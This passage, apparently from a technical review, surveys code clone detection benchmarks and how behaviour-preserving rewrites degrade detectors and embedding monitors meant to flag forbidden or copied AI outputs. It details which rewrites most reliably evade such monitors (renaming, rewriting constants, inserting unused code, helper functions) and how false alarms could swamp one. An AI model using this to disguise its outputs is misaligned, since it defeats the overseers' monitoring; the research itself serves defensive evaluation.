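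Names that let a detector score well in this way are a benchmark artefact, a feature of how the dataset was made that a detector can use instead of doing the intended task. The deep networks relied on names too. Yu and colleagues replaced the names of types, variables and methods with neutral ones, but kept calls to outside libraries. The scores of networks trained on the original code then fell to between 66% and 80%. Networks trained on the neutral names scored 91% to 94% on the original code. The networks could therefore learn to do without the names, but tended to rely on them when the training code included them. All these figures use BigCloneBench's own labels, so they measure how well a detector reproduces those labels, not how well it recognises equivalent code.

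Names provide some evidence of what code does. A method that calls `FTPClient` probably connects to a server, and programmers who solve the same problem often choose similar words. But renaming is the easiest rewrite, and someone who wants to disguise an output will not keep its names. Xu and colleagues found more generally that high benchmark scores do not consistently persist when code is rewritten without changing its behaviour.

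### "Same problem" as a stand-in for equivalence

Programming contests provide clone labels without anyone having to read the code. Many people write solutions to the same problem, and an automatic judge accepts those that pass its tests. Two accepted solutions to the same problem count as a clone pair, and solutions to different problems count as a non-clone pair.

Two datasets of this kind are common in the research. Google Code Jam was a yearly contest, and one collection of its entries from 2008 to 2020 has 2.43 million submissions to 332 problems. Many detectors use a selection with only 12 problems. OJClone, also known as POJ-104, comes from a teaching website and has 500 solutions in C or C++ to each of 104 exercises. Researchers often use only the first 15 exercises, which give 7,500 programs and about 28 million pairs. About 1.9 million of those pairs, or 6.7%, are clones.

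Variable names are much less useful for detecting clones in OJClone. Students name their variables `i`, `j` and `n` whatever the exercise, and the overlap in frequent names between exercises is 0.469. The names-only detector of Yu and colleagues had an F1 of only 70% on this dataset, while two of the deep networks scored 98% and 99%.

This kind of label indicates functional similarity rather than strict equivalence, because two accepted solutions may behave differently on inputs that the problem rules out. The distinction matters little for a monitor meant to find forbidden programs.

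The non-clones are a bigger weakness because they solve different problems and so usually differ in almost everything. The near-copy of `sum_even` that adds up the odd numbers would fail the judge's tests and never enter the dataset. A high score on OJClone therefore does not measure false alarms on near-copies, such as the repaired version of a vulnerable function.

SemanticCloneBench pairs answers to the same question on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its makers used votes on the site to judge whether answers worked, ran a conventional clone detector to discard pairs with similar text, and had two people check the rest. It contains 4,000 clone pairs, 1,000 each in Java, C, C# and Python. It has no non-clones, so researchers create them by pairing answers to different questions, which has the same drawback as in the contest datasets.

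FEMPD, a dataset of Java methods, comes closer to strict equivalence. Its 1,342 matching pairs consist of methods that pass each other's tests, and three judges confirmed each pair. It also has 852 non-matching pairs. These pairs are enough to test a detector but very few for training one.

Independent solutions may also differ from the semantic clones in working software. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) classified validated Type 4 clones in Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The most common label, at 22%, was for code that moved part of its logic into calls to other functions. Only 16% used a different algorithm, and even in those clones the comments had a mean similarity of 0.894, compared with 0.695 for the code. A monitor could use such comments as a clue unless someone deletes them.

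### Tasks that the detector has not trained on

Researchers usually split a benchmark's pairs at random, putting most into the training set and the rest into the test set. With 43 functions and millions of pairs, every common function ends up in both sets. A detector may then succeed by learning what file-copying code looks like, without learning to compare two programs in general. A detector that recognised only file copying could find 55% of the Weak Type 3/Type 4 pairs.

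In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) trained CodeBERT, a neural network for source code, on the CodeXGLUE copy of BigCloneBench and got an F1 of 94.4% on its usual test. On pairs from the rest of BigCloneBench that contained no code from training, F1 fell to 68.3%. On functions that they had not identified in the training data, F1 was 49.0% and recall was only 32.7%. Precision stayed near 98%, but about 97% of the labelled pairs in BigCloneBench are clones, so a detector that flagged pairs at random would also have a precision of around 97%. They could recover the function for only about 60% of the training pairs, so some of the functions they treated as new may have appeared in training.

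Kitsios and colleagues reviewed nine leading detectors and found that the original papers had tested all of them on functions seen in training. They also examined a commonly used subset of BigCloneBench with 40,000 pairs. The Copy File function made up 60% of the pairs, the three most frequent functions made up 90%, and only 10 of the 43 functions had ten pairs or more. They built a balanced version with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 functions.

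They then tested three detectors that take in code in different forms. CodeBERT reads it as text, ASTNN uses the syntax tree, and CodeGrid uses the layout of the code on the page, much as an image classifier would. Each went through three kinds of test:

- **Held-out function:** train on 22 functions and test on the remaining one, repeated for all 23.
- **New dataset:** train on BigCloneBench and test on SemanticCloneBench.
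- **New dataset, reversed:** train on SemanticCloneBench and test on BigCloneBench.

The table gives F1 in percent. Where there are two numbers, the second is the same detector's F1 after contrastive training, a different training method.

| Detector | Seen functions | Held-out function | New dataset | New dataset, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 → 85.7 | 65.7 → 84.1 | 63.2 → 67.6 |
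| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 → 73.6 | 65.2 → 70.7 | 42.7 → 68.3 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 → 75.6 | 63.8 → 64.4 | 49.8 → 67.2 |

With ordinary training, F1 fell by an average of 31 percentage points, which understates how badly the detectors did. The test sets contain equal numbers of clones and non-clones, so a detector that called every pair a clone would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. None of the six F1 scores from ordinary training reached 66.7% on a new dataset. Accuracy in all six cases was between 48.7% and 52.1%, about what random guessing would achieve.

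When Kitsios and colleagues split the balanced version at random, as before, the three detectors scored 94.0%, 97.8% and 92.5%, so balancing the pairs did not cause the drop. Differences in coding style between the datasets could explain part of the drop on a new dataset, but not the drop on held-out functions within BigCloneBench.

They also tested three language models as judges: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained the two programs to compare, an example clone pair and an example non-clone pair. In the "seen" condition, the examples came from the same function as the programs, and in the "unseen" condition they came from other functions. F1 was on average only 3 points lower in the unseen condition than in the seen one. The models' original training data may well have included code for all these functions, so "unseen" is a weaker condition for them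 than for the trained detectors.

The language models scored low even on seen functions, with an F1 of 63% to 70%, probably because BigCloneBench's labels are loose. On OJClone, where a program's only purpose is to solve the exercise, the same models scored 95% to 99%. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Each time the owner of an embedding monitor adds a newly discovered flaw or another licensed function to the reference set, the monitor has to recognise rewrites of an item that no training pair covered. Collecting labelled rewrites and retraining for every new item would lose the speed advantage of comparing vectors. Kitsios and colleagues describe a case at Microsoft in which developers found a piece of code that could corrupt a program's memory and searched for clones of it. They found the same flaw in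 three more places, which a detector that worked only for flaws in its training data would not have helped them do.

Even a fixed reference set can cover far more tasks than a benchmark. Earlier research found that blocks of code longer than about seven lines are mostly unique. Kitsios and colleagues infer that large software projects contain clones of many different functions, whereas the usual training sets cover 10 to 104. A frozen embedding isn't trained on clone labels, so it isn't fitted to those few functions. But someone still has to choose a similarity threshold, and one chosen on file-copying code may be wrong for code that does other things.

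### What contrastive training recovers

The ordinary detectors take two programs and output a probability that they are clones. Contrastive training works on the embeddings directly, by moving those of clones together and those of non-clones apart. Kitsios and colleagues used this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L = (1 / 2N) × Σ [ y × d² + (1 − y) × max(0, m − d)² ]

The sum runs over N training pairs. For each pair, d is the distance between the two embeddings, and y is 1 for a clone and 0 for a non-clone. The margin m sets how far apart non-clones have to be, and the best value was 0.5. A clone pair at a distance of 0.4 adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the sum, so training moves its two embeddings closer together. A non-clone pair at the same distance adds (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01, and one more than 0.5 apart adds nothing. After training, the detector reports a clone if the cosine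 similarity between the embeddings is at least 0.5. This makes it a standard embedding monitor, except that its network was trained for the task.

As the table shows, average F1 fell from 95.5% on seen functions to 64.4% on unseen ones, and contrastive training raised it to 73.0%, recovering about 9 of the 31 lost points. The gains were very uneven. CodeBERT's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 84.8% when it was trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench. In the other five tests on a new dataset, accuracy after contrastive training was between 51% and 67%. When ASTNN was trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on BigCloneBench, its F1 rose by almost 26 points, but its accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 58.2%.

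ASTNN did slightly worse on held-out functions with contrastive training, although the difference could be due to chance. Kitsios and colleagues examined 37 Copy File pairs that BigCloneBench counted as clones but ASTNN rejected after this training. In 33 of them, file copying was not the main purpose of at least one method. For example, one method copied a file, while the other also imported a security certificate. Under the stricter definition, ASTNN was right to reject these 33 pairs, but the benchmark counted the rejections as errors. The recovered 9 points may therefore be a slight underestimate for an owner who wants strict matches.

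A similar idea helped the language models a little, adding 3 points on average. Kitsios and colleagues chose the two examples in the prompt so that they shared one program, which drew attention to what separated a clone from a non-clone.

### Independent solutions as compiled programs

Security researchers often have only the compiled version of a program, the instructions that a processor runs. Their detectors are usually tested on pairs compiled from the same source code with different compilers. In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) added a harder set. They took C solutions from 16 weekly programming contests on AtCoder, kept those written entirely in one main function, and compiled them. They counted two solutions to the same problem as a match.

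The nine detectors had an AUC between 53% and 86% on these pairs. AUC fell most for HermesSim, which represents a function as a graph of the dependencies between its instructions. Its AUC was between 95% and 100% when the same source code was compiled with different compilers, and 100% when Fan and colleagues obfuscated the code with automatic tools. On independently written solutions it was 70%, the same as for FCatalog, a simple method that uses no machine learning.

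Its lowest-scoring match was for an easy problem. The program has to decide whether a train going from station X to station Y stops at station Z, on a line with stations numbered from 1 to N. One solution goes through the stations one at a time and compares each number with Z. The other tests whether Z lies between X and Y. Only the first has a loop, so their graphs have little in common. Unlike this pair, the rewrites that HermesSim handles well all start from one source program.

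Another detector, Trex, gave most of the pairs involving the first solution a higher score. Fan and colleagues attribute this to Trex's use of short records of what a function does when it runs. Those records may help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE and Gemini do not run the code and had higher AUCs (86% and 83%) than Trex (82%).

AUC also makes the results look better than they would be for a monitor that has to identify the matching item. When candidates were ranked by similarity, the best detector put a correct match first in only 34% of searches. These results are also for seen problems, because Fan and colleagues split the data by submission, so solutions to the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets. As before, the non-matches solve different problems, so they include no near-copies.

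### Newer detectors

Some recent work has moved away from BigCloneBench. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues) describes LWVIC4Code, a detector from September 2026 that compares embeddings by cosine similarity. It starts from CodeBERT and trains only on clone pairs. One part of its loss moves the embeddings of a pair together. Other parts keep the embeddings spread out, since otherwise the network could minimize the loss by giving every program the same vector.

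Marchezan and colleagues rejected BigCloneBench as mostly syntactic and used two datasets written partly by language models. Kamino has 78,771 pairs of Python programs. Several models wrote alternative solutions to the same task, and its creators kept those that passed unit tests and differed enough in their text. GPTCloneBench contains variants of SemanticCloneBench code that GPT-3 wrote and people checked. The labels in these two datasets are much better supported than those in BigCloneBench, and the programs are AI-written, like the outputs a monitor would check.

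The 19,288 pairs that GPTCloneBench labels as non-clones are Type 1 and Type 2 clones, because the benchmark is meant to separate semantic clones from plain copies. A detector that learned those labels would fail to flag an exact copy, which a monitor must catch. Marchezan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the Type 4 part of the benchmark.

LWVIC4Code reached an F1 of 93% on Kamino and between 87% and 98% on the four languages in GPTCloneBench. CodeBERT, trained with the contrastive method of Kitsios and colleagues, scored 87% on Kamino and between 57% and 90% on GPTCloneBench. LWVIC4Code clearly did better on the same data, but two of the old faults could still inflate the scores.

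The same tasks may appear in both the training and test data. Marchezan and colleagues trained on 80% of Kamino, and they acknowledge that the dataset may contain several implementations of one task. As evidence against overlap, they report that task descriptions in the two parts have a low average similarity of 0.16. If that average covers every combination of a training task and a test task, it doesn't rule out overlap. Nearly all such combinations involve different tasks, so the average would be low even if every test task also occurred in training.

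The choice of thresholds also makes the reported results optimistic. For each detector, dataset and language, Marchezan and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the result for the best one. LWVIC4Code's best threshold was 0.70 for Kamino, 0.75 for Java and 0.90 for C. Someone running a monitor has to set the threshold before knowing which outputs are matches, so their results would be somewhat worse.

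In a more demanding test, LWVIC4Code was trained only on the Python programs in Kamino and applied to GPTCloneBench pairs in other languages, with both programs of a pair in the same language. At the best threshold for each language, F1 was 92.5% for C# and slightly over 70% for C, compared with 97.7% and 86.6% after training on GPTCloneBench itself. This test is closer to using a monitor with a new reference set, but it changes the language as well as the tasks, so the results can't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar tasks.

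## Controlled rewriting: how trained detectors respond

The benchmarks described so far contain programs as originally written. To measure how rewriting affects detection, researchers take a detector that already scores well, rewrite some of the test programs without changing their behaviour, and run the detector again. The tasks and labels stay the same, so any drop in the score comes from the rewriting. For most trained detectors the drop is large, and training on rewritten code recovers only part of it.

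Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Machine Learning-Based Clone Detectors via Semantic-Preserving Code Transformations*, ran an early experiment of this kind with CloneGen, a tool that searches for combinations of 15 simple rewrites that get past a detector. The researchers paired each OJClone program with its own rewritten copy, much as a monitor would compare a stored item with a disguised version of it. The search exposed failures in detectors that had looked reliable. But because it keeps whatever fools the detector, its results apply to an evader who can test each attempt and don't indicate how often an ordinary rewrite would go unnoticed.

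### A test with 51 rewrites

Xu and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, called Systematic Code Transformation, in which the choice of rewrites didn't depend on the detectors' scores. Nine of their 51 rewrites change names and constants, 20 change expressions and statements, and 22 change conditionals and loops. The main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a pair of programs from a detector's usual test set and leave the first program alone.
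2. Apply all 51 rewrites to the second program wherever they are safe. The fixed order begins with deleting redundant code and ends with renaming variables and inserting new unused code.
3. Check that the rewritten program is still valid.
4. Run the same trained detector, with the same threshold, on the old pair and the new one.

Xu and colleagues checked the rewritten code more thoroughly in some datasets than in others. For the contest programs, every rewrite compiled if its original did, which covered 557 programs from Google Code Jam and 2,655 from OJClone. They ran 383 of the Google Code Jam rewrites and 782 of the OJClone rewrites alongside their originals, on 5,282 inputs in total, and found no difference in behaviour. The methods in BigCloneBench can't run without the rest of their projects, so Xu and colleagues could only check the syntax of those rewrites.

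The study tested ten trained detectors and four language models. Among the trained detectors, Toma, CC2Vec, CodeBERT and Mamba process code as a sequence of words and symbols. ASTNN, xASTNN, DSFM and MRT-OAST use the syntax tree, while FA-AST and GraphCodeBERT add information on how data or control moves through the program. The language models received both programs and a short prompt asking whether they "perform a similar task". One of these models, Jev, returns a score instead of a written answer.

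The table gives F1 in percent before and after all 51 rewrites.

| Detector | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toma | 94.2 → 0.1 | 55.5 → 3.4 | 42.6 → 7.3 |
| CC2Vec | 92.4 → 50.7 | 88.0 → 2.2 | 92.1 → 68.4 |
| CodeBERT | 94.0 → 78.5 | 94.1 → 19.9 | 99.7 → 52.9 |
| Mamba | 93.7 → 78.1 | 95.6 → 7.5 | 98.5 → 35.3 |
| ASTNN | 95.9 → 88.6 | 93.0 → 28.8 | 97.2 → 73.8 |
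| xASTNN | 96.6 → 88.6 | 92.9 → 15.7 | 99.3 → 90.4 |
| DSFM | 96.5 → 53.5 | 97.3 → 7.6 | 99.6 → 84.7 |
| MRT-OAST | 76.7 → 38.6 | 100 → 14.6 | 99.7 → no result |
| FA-AST | 91.7 → 83.5 | 99.0 → 43.5 | 94.6 → 77.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.5 → 83.4 | 94.8 → 11.8 | 99.3 → 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 → 47.9 | 83.7 → 68.3 | 85.9 → 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6 → 40.9 | 99.2 → 73.2 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.7 → 14.8 | 98.5 → 57.6 | 96.5 → 82.6 |
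| Jev | 39.7 → 38.4 | 99.8 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 92.5 |

Before rewriting, trained detectors scored above 90% on a dataset in 25 cases, and in 21 of those the score fell by at least 10 points after rewriting. The losses were largest on Google Code Jam, where about one in five test pairs is a clone, so flagging every pair would give an F1 of about 33%. After rewriting, nine of the ten trained detectors scored below that, including MRT-OAST, which had started with a perfect score.

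Two of the four exceptions are not real successes. ASTNN and xASTNN lost less than 8 points on BigCloneBench, but after rewriting they flagged almost 99% of non-clones as clones. About 80% of their test pairs on that dataset are clones, so flagging every pair would score about 88.6%, the same as both detectors. The other two exceptions are FA-AST on BigCloneBench, which lost 8 points, and xASTNN on OJClone, which lost 9.

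A detector's original score poorly predicted how much of that score it would keep after the code was rewritten. On the same OJClone test, CodeBERT and xASTNN started within half a point of each other but ended 37 points apart. However, when Xu and colleagues generated the rewrites three times with different random choices, F1 fell each time for every trained detector they could test fully.

On Google Code Jam, the language models lost between 8 and 41 points, while every trained detector lost at least 52. Jev kept an F1 of 91.4%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did much worse because its recall fell from 97% to 40%, although it raised no false alarms. The low scores on BigCloneBench are weak evidence about the effect of rewriting because they were already low before the code was rewritten, probably due to the many wrong clone labels in that dataset. Better results are probably possible, since Xu and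 colleagues used only one prompt and none of the four language models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

### Which rewrites matter

Reordering code barely changed the trained detectors' F1 scores. The change was less than one point in 27 of the 29 combinations of detector and dataset with results, and the largest drop was 2.1 points. Reordering changed 90% of the Google Code Jam programs, so the effect isn't small because few programs could be reordered. On that dataset, CodeBERT's F1 fell by 0.1 points when Xu and colleagues reordered code, 29 when they replaced one construction with another, and 74 when they added or removed redundant code.

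This fits the earlier finding that a detector can do well on BigCloneBench from an unordered list of names. Swapping two independent statements doesn't change which words the program contains, while renaming and inserting code do.

Xu and colleagues renamed 15 identifiers in a Google Code Jam program, changing `numCases` to `lie` and `caseNum` to `nPeeks`, for example. The operations, their order and the printed text stayed the same. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT each recognised all 21 clone pairs containing this program before the renaming and none afterwards. Xu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so the result doesn't show how often renaming typically has this effect. Replacing the identifiers with numbered names in order of appearance would remove the difference between the two versions.

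On OJClone, rewriting constants, such as `5` as `(2+3)`, lowered F1 more than changing any other part of the code for all nine trained detectors with results. CodeBERT lost 25 points and ASTNN lost 20.

Converting `for` loops to `while` loops, as in the restructured version of `sum_even`, lowered ASTNN's score on Google Code Jam by 70 points but CodeBERT's by less than one. Converting the same loops to `do-while` loops, which test their condition at the end of each round, reduced CodeBERT's score by a similar amount. But of all the pairs that either conversion caused CodeBERT to misclassify, only 38% were misclassified after both. A small average loss from one version of a rewrite therefore doesn't show that another version is safe.

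Repeating a rewrite can reduce detector performance further. Xu and colleagues inserted short calculations with no effect on the result, up to four times at each suitable place in a program. On Google Code Jam, the ten trained detectors lost a median of about 25 points after one round and 70 after four. After four rounds, the programs were more than four times their original length. Inserting branches that never run made the programs grow just as much but lowered performance by 48 points, so length wasn't the only cause.

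Ordinary compilers already undo some of these changes by replacing `(2+3)` with `5` and deleting calculations whose results are never used. Xu and colleagues didn't test detectors on code cleaned up in this way, so their results apply to detectors that receive the rewritten code as it is.

### Lost separation and misplaced thresholds

Rewriting can lower a detector's F1 with or without reducing its ability to separate clones from non-clones. Suppose a detector gives clones a score of 0.9 and non-clones 0.3, and its threshold is 0.8. If rewriting lowers the clones' scores to 0.6, the detector misses all of them. But they still score above the non-clones, so the AUC remains 100% and lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch them all. If the clones' scores fall to 0.3 instead, the AUC is 50% and no threshold can separate the two groups.

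The second kind of failure, lost separation, was the main problem on Google Code Jam. The eight trained detectors that provided scores there all had an AUC of at least 95.9% before rewriting. After rewriting, seven of them fell to between 36.6% and 57.3%, which is close to guessing or worse. FA-AST fell to 75.1%.

Xu and colleagues then looked for the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 on the rewritten pairs. Choosing that threshold requires the correct answers, so the result is only an upper limit on what retuning could achieve. DSFM's F1 rose from 7.6% to 34.5%, about the same as flagging every pair would have scored. For all seven detectors that had lost separation, the best possible F1 was between 32.7% and 35.0%.

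ASTNN's results on OJClone are closer to what a misplaced threshold would produce. Its F1 fell from 97.2% to 73.8%, but its AUC was still 98.1%. After rewriting, many clones scored closer to the threshold and some fell below it, but most still scored higher than the non-clones. Even so, using the best threshold raised F1 by only 3 points, to 76.9%.

Lowering the threshold can recover so little despite a high AUC because this dataset has about 14 non-clones for every clone. Suppose a lower threshold catches 80% of clones with a false positive rate of only 2%. For every 100 clones, there are 1,400 non-clones, so the detector raises 80 correct alarms and 28 false ones, which gives a precision of 74%.

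Retuning the threshold could help GraphCodeBERT more on OJClone. After rewriting, its precision was 94% but its recall was only 50%, which suggests that its threshold was too strict for the new scores. The best threshold raised its F1 by 9 points, to 74%. Jev's F1 rose by 6 points on the same dataset, to 98.3%, which is higher than its F1 at the original threshold before rewriting.

A monitor's owner can measure AUC on labelled examples of rewritten code to find out which problem they have. If the AUC is near 50%, they need a different model or some way to undo the rewrites. If it is high, a lower threshold may help, but these datasets make lowering the threshold look safer than it is, because few of their non-clones are near-copies.

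### False alarms and truncated input

Rewriting also makes some unrelated programs look alike. CodeBERT's precision and recall on Google Code Jam imply a false positive rate of about 1% before rewriting and 11% afterwards. In one program, Xu and colleagues added arithmetic with no effect to five integer expressions, for example by changing `i` to `i - 0` and `T` to `T * 1`. On the 283 test pairs that match this program with a non-clone, CodeBERT's false alarms rose from 6 to 78, and GraphCodeBERT's rose from 0 to 80.

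Someone could make a monitor less useful without hiding anything. Harmless programs with odd but valid expressions might match stored items, and enough of these false alarms would make real alarms hard to find.

Limits on input length cause part of the damage. In this set-up, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT take only about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each program, and Mamba takes about 1,000 from both programs together. The software cuts off the rest, so rewrites that lengthen a program can push the code that matters past the limit.

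To estimate the size of this effect, Xu and colleagues compared programs that the same rewrites had lengthened by similar proportions, some past the input limit and others not. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT stopped recognising 15.8% of the clones that crossed the limit and 8.8% of those that stayed within it. Such errors were more common beyond the limit in all nine pairings of detector and dataset. An embedding model that accepts longer inputs would avoid the errors caused by the limit, but errors were also common in programs that stayed within it.

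### How far the results apply to an embedding monitor

Four of the trained detectors clearly embed each program separately, as a monitor does: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, ASTNN and xASTNN. In *xASTNN* (2023), the network splits a program's syntax tree into one small tree per statement and embeds each one. It then reads the sequence in both directions to add information about neighbouring statements, and produces a vector by keeping the largest value in each position.

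Mamba and the four language models receive both programs as a single input, and Toma uses measures of how similar the two programs' tokens are. Mamba still lost 88 points on Google Code Jam and Toma lost 94 on BigCloneBench, although processing both programs together could in principle help a detector match up their parts. Embedding programs separately is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that trained detectors fail. Why the language models did better is less clear, because they differ from the trained detectors in size and training as well as in how they take in the code.

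Even the four detectors that embed programs separately pass the two vectors to a trained classifier, whereas many monitors just compute the cosine of two frozen embeddings.

When ASTNN and xASTNN process several programs together, they add zeros to the shorter ones to equalize their lengths, and these zeros can change the resulting vectors. Xu and colleagues usually processed 32 pairs at a time. When they processed one pair at a time, ASTNN's F1 on the unchanged BigCloneBench pairs fell from 95.9% to 88.8%, barely above the score for flagging every pair. A monitor that checked outputs one by one would get the lower score. On Google Code Jam, processing one pair at a time hardly changed the original scores but slightly increased the losses from rewriting.

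The test is also harder than the usual case of a disguised copy. The two programs in each pair were already different solutions to the same problem, or different methods with the same label, before Xu and colleagues rewrote one of them. When a monitor compares a stored item with a rewritten copy of it, the two texts were identical before the rewrite, as in the CloneGen test. The losses in the table may therefore be larger than a monitor's losses on such copies.

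In another respect, the test is too easy, because none of the 51 rewrites uses a new algorithm, calls different library functions, or moves code into helper functions. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of research that tests code models with rewritten programs, reports that few researchers restructure functions or change library calls. An AI model told to disguise a program can do both in a single answer.

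Xu and colleagues kept each dataset's own clone labels, including the doubtful ones in BigCloneBench. Their comparison still shows whether a detector gives the same answer after a rewrite, but not whether the original answer was right.

### Training on rewritten programs

Zhang and colleagues added rewritten programs from CloneGen to the training data, which made detectors more robust to the kinds of rewrite that CloneGen produces. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea, InvPT, in a setting much closer to a monitor. Its networks embed each program separately, and cosine similarity alone determines the closest matches.

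They used POJ-104, the collection behind OJClone, and three sets of contest solutions in Java, Python and C++. Each program in turn served as a query, and the task was to find the other solutions to the same problem. The score was MAP@R, which works as follows. If a query has R correct matches, the test looks only at the R most similar programs:

MAP@R = (1/R) × Σ P(i) × c(i), for i from 1 to R

Here c(i) is 1 if the program in position i is a correct match and 0 otherwise, and P(i) is the share of correct matches among the first i programs. If a query has four correct matches and two of them appear in the top four, in first and third place, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 42%. The final figure is the average over all queries.

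He and colleagues used six rewrites: renaming variables, converting loops in either direction, two ways of rewriting additions such as `x += 1`, and reversing an `if` condition while swapping its branches. In the main test, they applied all six in turn to each program. The loop rewrites and one of the addition rewrites don't apply to Python in their set-up. The table shows the results for CodeBERT in percent.

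| Test set | Original code | Rewritten code | Rewritten code, after InvPT | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java250 | 77.3 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 31% |
| Python800 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 39% |
| C++1400 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 31.4 | 19% |
| POJ-104 | 85.5 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 21% |

The second and third columns show that the weakness Xu and colleagues found isn't limited to detectors with a classifier. With plain cosine similarity, six or fewer simple rewrites lowered CodeBERT's score by 22 to 31 points. CodeSage fell from 72.4% to 25.9% on the Java set, despite having about ten times as many parameters as CodeBERT. All these networks had been trained for the retrieval task. He and colleagues also rewrote the whole test set, whereas someone hiding from a monitor can change only the output, not the stored item.

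InvPT adds a stage of training before the network learns to find matching programs:

1. Take a large collection of Java and Python functions and make several variants of each, with one rewrite per variant.
2. Hide 15% of the tokens in both versions and train the network to predict them.
3. At the same time, apply contrastive training, counting versions of the same function as clones and different functions as non-clones.

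For a function i with a set P of other versions in the same training batch, the loss for the third step is

L = −(1/|P|) × Σ log [ exp(cos(i, p)/0.1) / Σ exp(cos(i, j)/0.1) ]

The outer sum runs over the versions p in P, and the inner sum runs over every other program j in the batch. Suppose the batch contains one rewritten version of i and two unrelated functions, whose cosines with i are 0.5 and 0.3. If the rewritten version has a cosine of 0.9, the fraction in brackets is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If its cosine is 0.5, the fraction is 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.76, so training pulls the two versions closer. Simpler losses of this type allow only one correct match per function, so they would push its other variants away as if they were unrelated.

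He and colleagues applied the method to four networks. It improved retrieval of rewritten code in all 16 combinations of network and test set, by a median of 8 points, and usually improved results on the original code a little too. But it recovered a median of only 29.6% of the loss (range 2.9% to 49.3%).

They name the third, contrastive step as the main source of the gains. Their figures support this for the C and C++ sets but not for Java and Python, where a version of CodeBERT that went through only the first two steps already gained 5.0 of the 8.1 points and 6.1 of the 8.4 points, respectively. They did not train a comparison network for longer on code without rewrites, so some of the gains may have come simply from seeing more code. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

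Some of the benefit carried over to a new language. This stage of training used no rewritten C or C++, but scores on the C++ set still rose by 3.4 to 5.8 points. However, the test only combined kinds of rewrite that the networks had been trained on separately. He and colleagues say the result doesn't show robustness to other kinds.

*Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) tested other rewrites directly. The researchers trained CodeBERT to detect clones among solutions to programming-contest problems, then tested it on problems not used in training. During training, each program had a 50% chance of receiving one of four kinds of rewrite, such as renaming variables or converting loops. The researchers compared two implementations of these four kinds. One came from earlier research. The other was written by a language model, and they kept the versions that changed a detector's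 scores most.

Training on the first implementation helped mainly against that implementation. It helped only slightly against the language model's versions, even though those also renamed variables and converted loops. Training on the language model's versions worked better and made CodeBERT more robust to both implementations.

Neither kind of training helped much against unfamiliar kinds of rewrite. Hooda and colleagues also had a language model invent 20 new ones, including wrapping code in nested functions and flattening arrays, and even the better training brought only a slight improvement against these. A monitor trained on every known kind of rewrite can still offer little protection against one that a language model invents.

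## How far rewriting moves a program's embedding

Rewriting a program usually moves its embedding only a short way, which helps a monitor that compares frozen embeddings. But many embedding models place programs with a different function just as close, so the monitor may not be able to distinguish them from rewrites.

### Shifts in 14 embedding models

Sun and colleagues measured these distances for 14 models released between 2022 and 2025, four built for code and ten for general text. They took 100 short functions in each of C++, Java and Python and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five ways at three strengths, for a total of 4,500 rewrites. They kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and a second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, confirmed that it made the requested kind of change without changing what the function does. People also inspected a fifth of the rewrites.

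The strength of a rewrite is the share of the program's blocks (roughly, its statements) that differ between the two versions. A light rewrite changes up to a third of them, a medium one up to two thirds, and a heavy one more than that. For each pair, Sun and colleagues calculated

shift = (1 − cos(original, rewrite)) × 100

A shift of 0 means the embedding's direction did not change. The largest average shift in the study, 45.3, corresponds to a cosine of 0.547, and a shift of 2.85 corresponds to 0.971. The table converts the shifts to cosines. The median columns show the median of the 14 models' averages.

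| Kind of change | Light, median | Heavy, median | Heavy, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control flow, such as loops and branches | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.833 to 0.981 |
| Data and declarations | 0.988 | 0.935 | 0.757 to 0.970 |
| Names, layout and comments | 0.970 | 0.915 | 0.712 to 0.958 |
| Function boundaries | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.629 to 0.953 |
| Unused code | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.547 to 0.943 |

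Control-flow changes, like the loop conversion in `sum_even`, moved the embedding least in every model and at every strength. Trained detectors can react quite differently, as ASTNN did to the same conversion. Adding a lot of unused code moved the embedding furthest in 13 of the 14 models. In the other, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, moving code into or out of helper functions had the largest effect.

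This order doesn't hold everywhere. Among light rewrites, changes to names and layout caused the largest shift in eight models. In the three Qwen3 models, heavy changes to names and layout also moved embeddings further than heavy changes to function boundaries did.

A rewrite that only inserts unused code also has to roughly triple the program's length to count as heavy, because more than two thirds of the finished program must be new. A heavy control-flow rewrite can replace the same share of blocks without lengthening the program, so the two kinds of change are not equally large even at the same strength.

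A monitor with a similarity threshold of 0.90 would miss the average program with heavy unused code in eight of the 14 models, but the average heavy control-flow rewrite in only two.

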